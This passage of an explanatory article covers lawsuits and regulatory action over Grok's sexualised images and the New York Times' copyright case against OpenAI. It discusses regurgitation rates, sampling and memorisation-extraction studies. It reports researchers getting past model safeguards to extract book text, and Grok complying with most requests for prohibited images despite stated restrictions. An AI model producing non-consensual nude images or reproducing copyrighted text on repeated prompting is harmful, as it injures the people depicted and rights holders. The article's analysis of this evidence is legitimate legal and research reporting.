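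Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported Ofcom's concerns about X in October, which were about hate and terrorist content and did not settle the question of Grok's pictures.

An Amsterdam court went furthest. It banned Grok from making nude pictures of people without their consent, according to Sostav's *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия*, a Russian trade-press report. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each company. The court accepted that users could get around the filters despite X's stated safeguards. The ban covers the developer, and the platform for as long as its users can reach the tool.

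*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued in November over the sexualised images. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. It applies to the tool regardless of how many attempts a user makes.

### The Times's examples and OpenAI's reply

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Exhibit J of the complaint contained 100 examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reproducing long stretches of Times articles almost word for word. Lawyers on both sides call this regurgitation.

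OpenAI replied in January 2024 that such copying was a "rare bug" and that the Times was not telling the full story (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*). It suggested that the newspaper had either told the model to reproduce the text or picked its examples from many attempts.

In a court motion on 26 February 2024, OpenAI alleged that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce the examples, and had used article excerpts, a bug in the model and deceptive prompts, according to BTW Media. OpenAI also said the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products.

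"Tens of thousands" of attempts could mean a success rate of one in 200, if 20,000 attempts produced the 100 examples, or one in 900, if it took 90,000. A person sending one request a minute could make 200 attempts in under three and a half hours. These rates include attempts on any articles the model could never reproduce, so the rate for the articles in the exhibit may have been higher.

The Times answered in March 2024 that the hacking accusation was false and irrelevant. It said it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying, with short extracts from its own articles as prompts. This response defends the purpose of the attempts but does not establish how many there were.

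OpenAI may have taken its figure from its own records. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the Times, say that shortly after the suit OpenAI searched its logs of API requests for the examples in Exhibit J. They also allege that it destroyed virtually all of those logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was asking the judge to make the Times hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and to let OpenAI question the paper's consultant. Those records could confirm OpenAI's claim, which it had first made more than two years earlier.

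No ruling has settled the number of attempts. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims but let the main copyright claims continue, including the claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the decision did not test either side's account of the attempts. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists a further order on 6 August 2026 that dismissed more claims.

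### Reproductions in ordinary conversations

OpenAI's argument now depends less on how the Times produced its examples and more on how rarely other users see anything similar. On 4 September 2026 it asked the court for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The table shows the main tests that OpenAI describes in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). OpenAI selected and summarised the results, including those of the publishers' experts.

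| Test | Carried out by | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of users' conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions (0.00012%) |
| Requests about 710 random articles | OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 outputs | None |
| Deliberate extraction from 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Deliberate extraction | Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Part of the text from under 2.6% of articles, and under 4.4% of each of those on average |

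The publishers' experts also searched the logs and, according to OpenAI, found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The lowest figure can't come from the 20 million conversations alone, because it would equal less than half a conversation. OpenAI says the longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words. Passages of that length, about one long sentence, support OpenAI's claim that ordinary users rarely get a substitute for the newspaper.

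However, the 0.00012% rate counts every conversation, including those about recipes and homework. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to their claims about outputs, which leaves fewer than 2,000 conversations. If all 24 reproductions were among those, more than 1.2% of the relevant conversations contained one. Both rates can be right, since the first is for ChatGPT's overall traffic and the second for people who ask about these publishers' articles.

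A very low rate can also produce many reproductions when there are enough conversations. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) puts the number of logs OpenAI had preserved in the tens of billions. At 24 reproductions per 20 million conversations, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 reproductions.

The test of 710 articles has a similar limit. There were no reproductions, so probably no more than about 0.4% of the articles are easy to reproduce with that kind of request. But the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and 0.4% of those would be more than 40,000.

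OpenAI describes the 250 million prompts as an extreme effort that used settings unavailable to consumers. But if the experts covered most of those 10.8 million works, they sent an average of only about 23 prompts per work. Even at under 2.6% of the works, text from as many as 280,000 articles could have been reproduced, though OpenAI says that little of each was.

### The dispute over the conversation sample

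The publishers argue that the court shouldn't let OpenAI rely on the 20 million conversations at all. They had asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In their July motion, they say OpenAI then replaced about 10% of the selected conversations, partly because it had kept deleting data after a court order to preserve it. They also accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles.

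OpenAI denies this. In August it replied that it had neither violated a preservation order nor misrepresented what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the allegations were "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy (*OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026).

The replaced conversations probably matter less than the argument implies. Even if reproductions were ten times as common in the missing 10% as in the rest, the sample would have shown about 46 instead of 24, which is still only two or three per million conversations.

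Other gaps could be more serious. The publishers say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations that users had erased or held with chat history turned off, and people who ask for something they shouldn't have may be more likely to erase chats or turn off history. The publishers also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. Copying in those conversations doesn't depend on what the model has memorised.

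The date of a conversation also matters. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation. A low rate of regurgitation in later conversations may be due more to the filter than to the model, so a sample that mixes the two periods can't show how much the model would reproduce without the filter.

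According to OpenAI, the publishers' lawyers failed to disclose that they had funded a key study. The court granted OpenAI's motion to strike the study in October, and the publishers withdrew it.

The publishers filed their opposition to summary judgment on 23 October. They argue that OpenAI must prove its copying didn't harm their market, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). On 2 November, Rijo reported that the judge had not yet ruled.

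### The chance that a memorised passage appears at least once

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) measure how likely a model is to produce a passage at least once in n sampled outputs, which bears directly on this dispute. The older test for memorisation gives the model the beginning of a passage, lets it continue by greedy decoding, and checks whether the rest matches, so it gives a yes or a no from a single output.

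The chance of the passage appearing in one output is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens. The at-least-once formula from the earlier section gives the chance that it appears at least once in n outputs. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 98%, it reproduces the passage in about 36% of outputs. At 90% per token, the rate falls to about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one reproduction is about 40% within 100 outputs and over 99% within 1,000. At 80%, a person would need about 70,000 attempts on average to get one reproduction.

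Greedy decoding can overstate or understate how often users would see a passage. It would reproduce the second passage every time, because the correct token is always the most probable, but an ordinary user with random sampling would see the passage about once in 200 attempts. Suppose instead that 49 of a passage's 50 tokens are almost certain and the other has a probability of 40%, behind a rival at 60%. Greedy decoding would never reproduce that passage, but a user with random sampling would have a 40% chance of seeing it on each attempt and a 99% chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts.

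Someone who knows a model's token probabilities can calculate how likely it is to reproduce a passage without generating thousands of outputs. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They found that about 42% of the first Harry Potter book consisted of passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce, 50 tokens at a time, in more than half of its outputs. Regenerating repeatedly would add little for those passages.

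Outsiders usually can't see these probabilities for commercial models, so they have to generate text and compare it with the original. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this with four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter book that each model reproduced nearly word for word.

| Model | Share of the book reproduced |
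|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get past safeguards in the Anthropic and OpenAI models but not in the other two. Because of its safeguards, GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts in some cases and eventually refused to continue. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking, and the companies have since released newer models. The web contains many copies of a famous novel's text and few copies of most news articles, so the results are weak evidence of how much of the Times's archive a model could reproduce. They do show that a model that rarely reproduces text in ordinary conversations may still have memorised a whole book.

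One success in 50,000 attempts still shows that the model learned the text, because a long word-for-word match can't plausibly arise by luck. But it is almost no evidence of how often readers use ChatGPT in place of the newspaper, so the number of attempts matters much more for that legal question.

### A rights holder who repeats attempts

OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies of old articles. If so, the Times's consultant was probing them, though for a good reason.

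A detector would probably rate the consultant as more suspicious than a reader trying to avoid paying for a subscription. The reader may try a few times for one article, while someone gathering evidence has to try many articles and repeat each request enough times to measure how often it succeeds. The consultant's log would contain many similar requests, many refusals and a fixed target. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok also looked like abusers, because their requests resembled those of someone harassing a colleague. Only facts outside the log, such as the consent of the people in the photos, showed that they were not.

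The Times also already had the articles, so getting the model to reproduce them didn't give it anything new to read for free. A company could allow for such cases by giving rights holders approved access for testing, as OpenAI does for some security researchers. But the company would then choose who may collect evidence against it, and could withdraw permission when the results were embarrassing. It would be better for an independent body to grant this access.

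OpenAI cites an earlier copyright case in which rights holders also searched persistently. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Google could copy whole books to build a search tool that showed short extracts. Researchers for the authors had extracted 16% of a book's text, and OpenAI points out that the publishers' experts extracted less than 4.4% of each article on average.

The comparison leaves out that Google's tool was designed to show the same extracts each time someone repeated a search, while repeating a prompt to a chatbot can reveal new text. The percentages also depend on how hard the researchers tried, so 4.4% is the result for a particular number of prompts, not an upper limit.

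### Intent, burden of proof and company accounts

Both companies blamed the person making the request. X threatened the users who prompted Grok, and OpenAI accused the Times of manipulating ChatGPT. The argument is stronger for OpenAI because ChatGPT rarely reproduced articles in ordinary conversations, and even OpenAI's critics needed many requests to get long passages. Grok complied with most of the Reuters requests, including after X announced its restrictions. When a product usually gives prohibited content to anyone who asks, the user's intent matters for punishing that user but doesn't explain the product's failure.

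The cases also differ in how easily outsiders could check the companies' claims. Grok posted its pictures in public, so a campaign group could draw a sample within weeks. ChatGPT conversations are private, and the publishers needed a court order to get a sample. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, two years after the Times sued. The first version of the sample contained 19 billion redactions, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". The Times has spent more than $28 million on its legal fights with AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a freelance journalist who suspected the same copying could not have afforded to get this far.

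The law can shift some of this burden to the company. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess its own risks before anyone proves harm, although X's reports show that a company can leave out the relevant product. In the Times case, the parties still disagree about who must prove the effect on the market.

Neither company has published the number of attempts per user, the share of attempts refused, or the share of refused users who later succeeded. These figures would settle the question of repetition, but they can be calculated only while the logs exist. In the Times case, the order to preserve all output logs came in May 2025, almost 17 months after the suit began. The European Commission acted sooner with X, ordering it on 8 January 2026 to keep its internal documents and data on Grok, according to tportal's *EK traži od X-a da sačuva sve dokumente*. That order runs only to the end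 of 2026.
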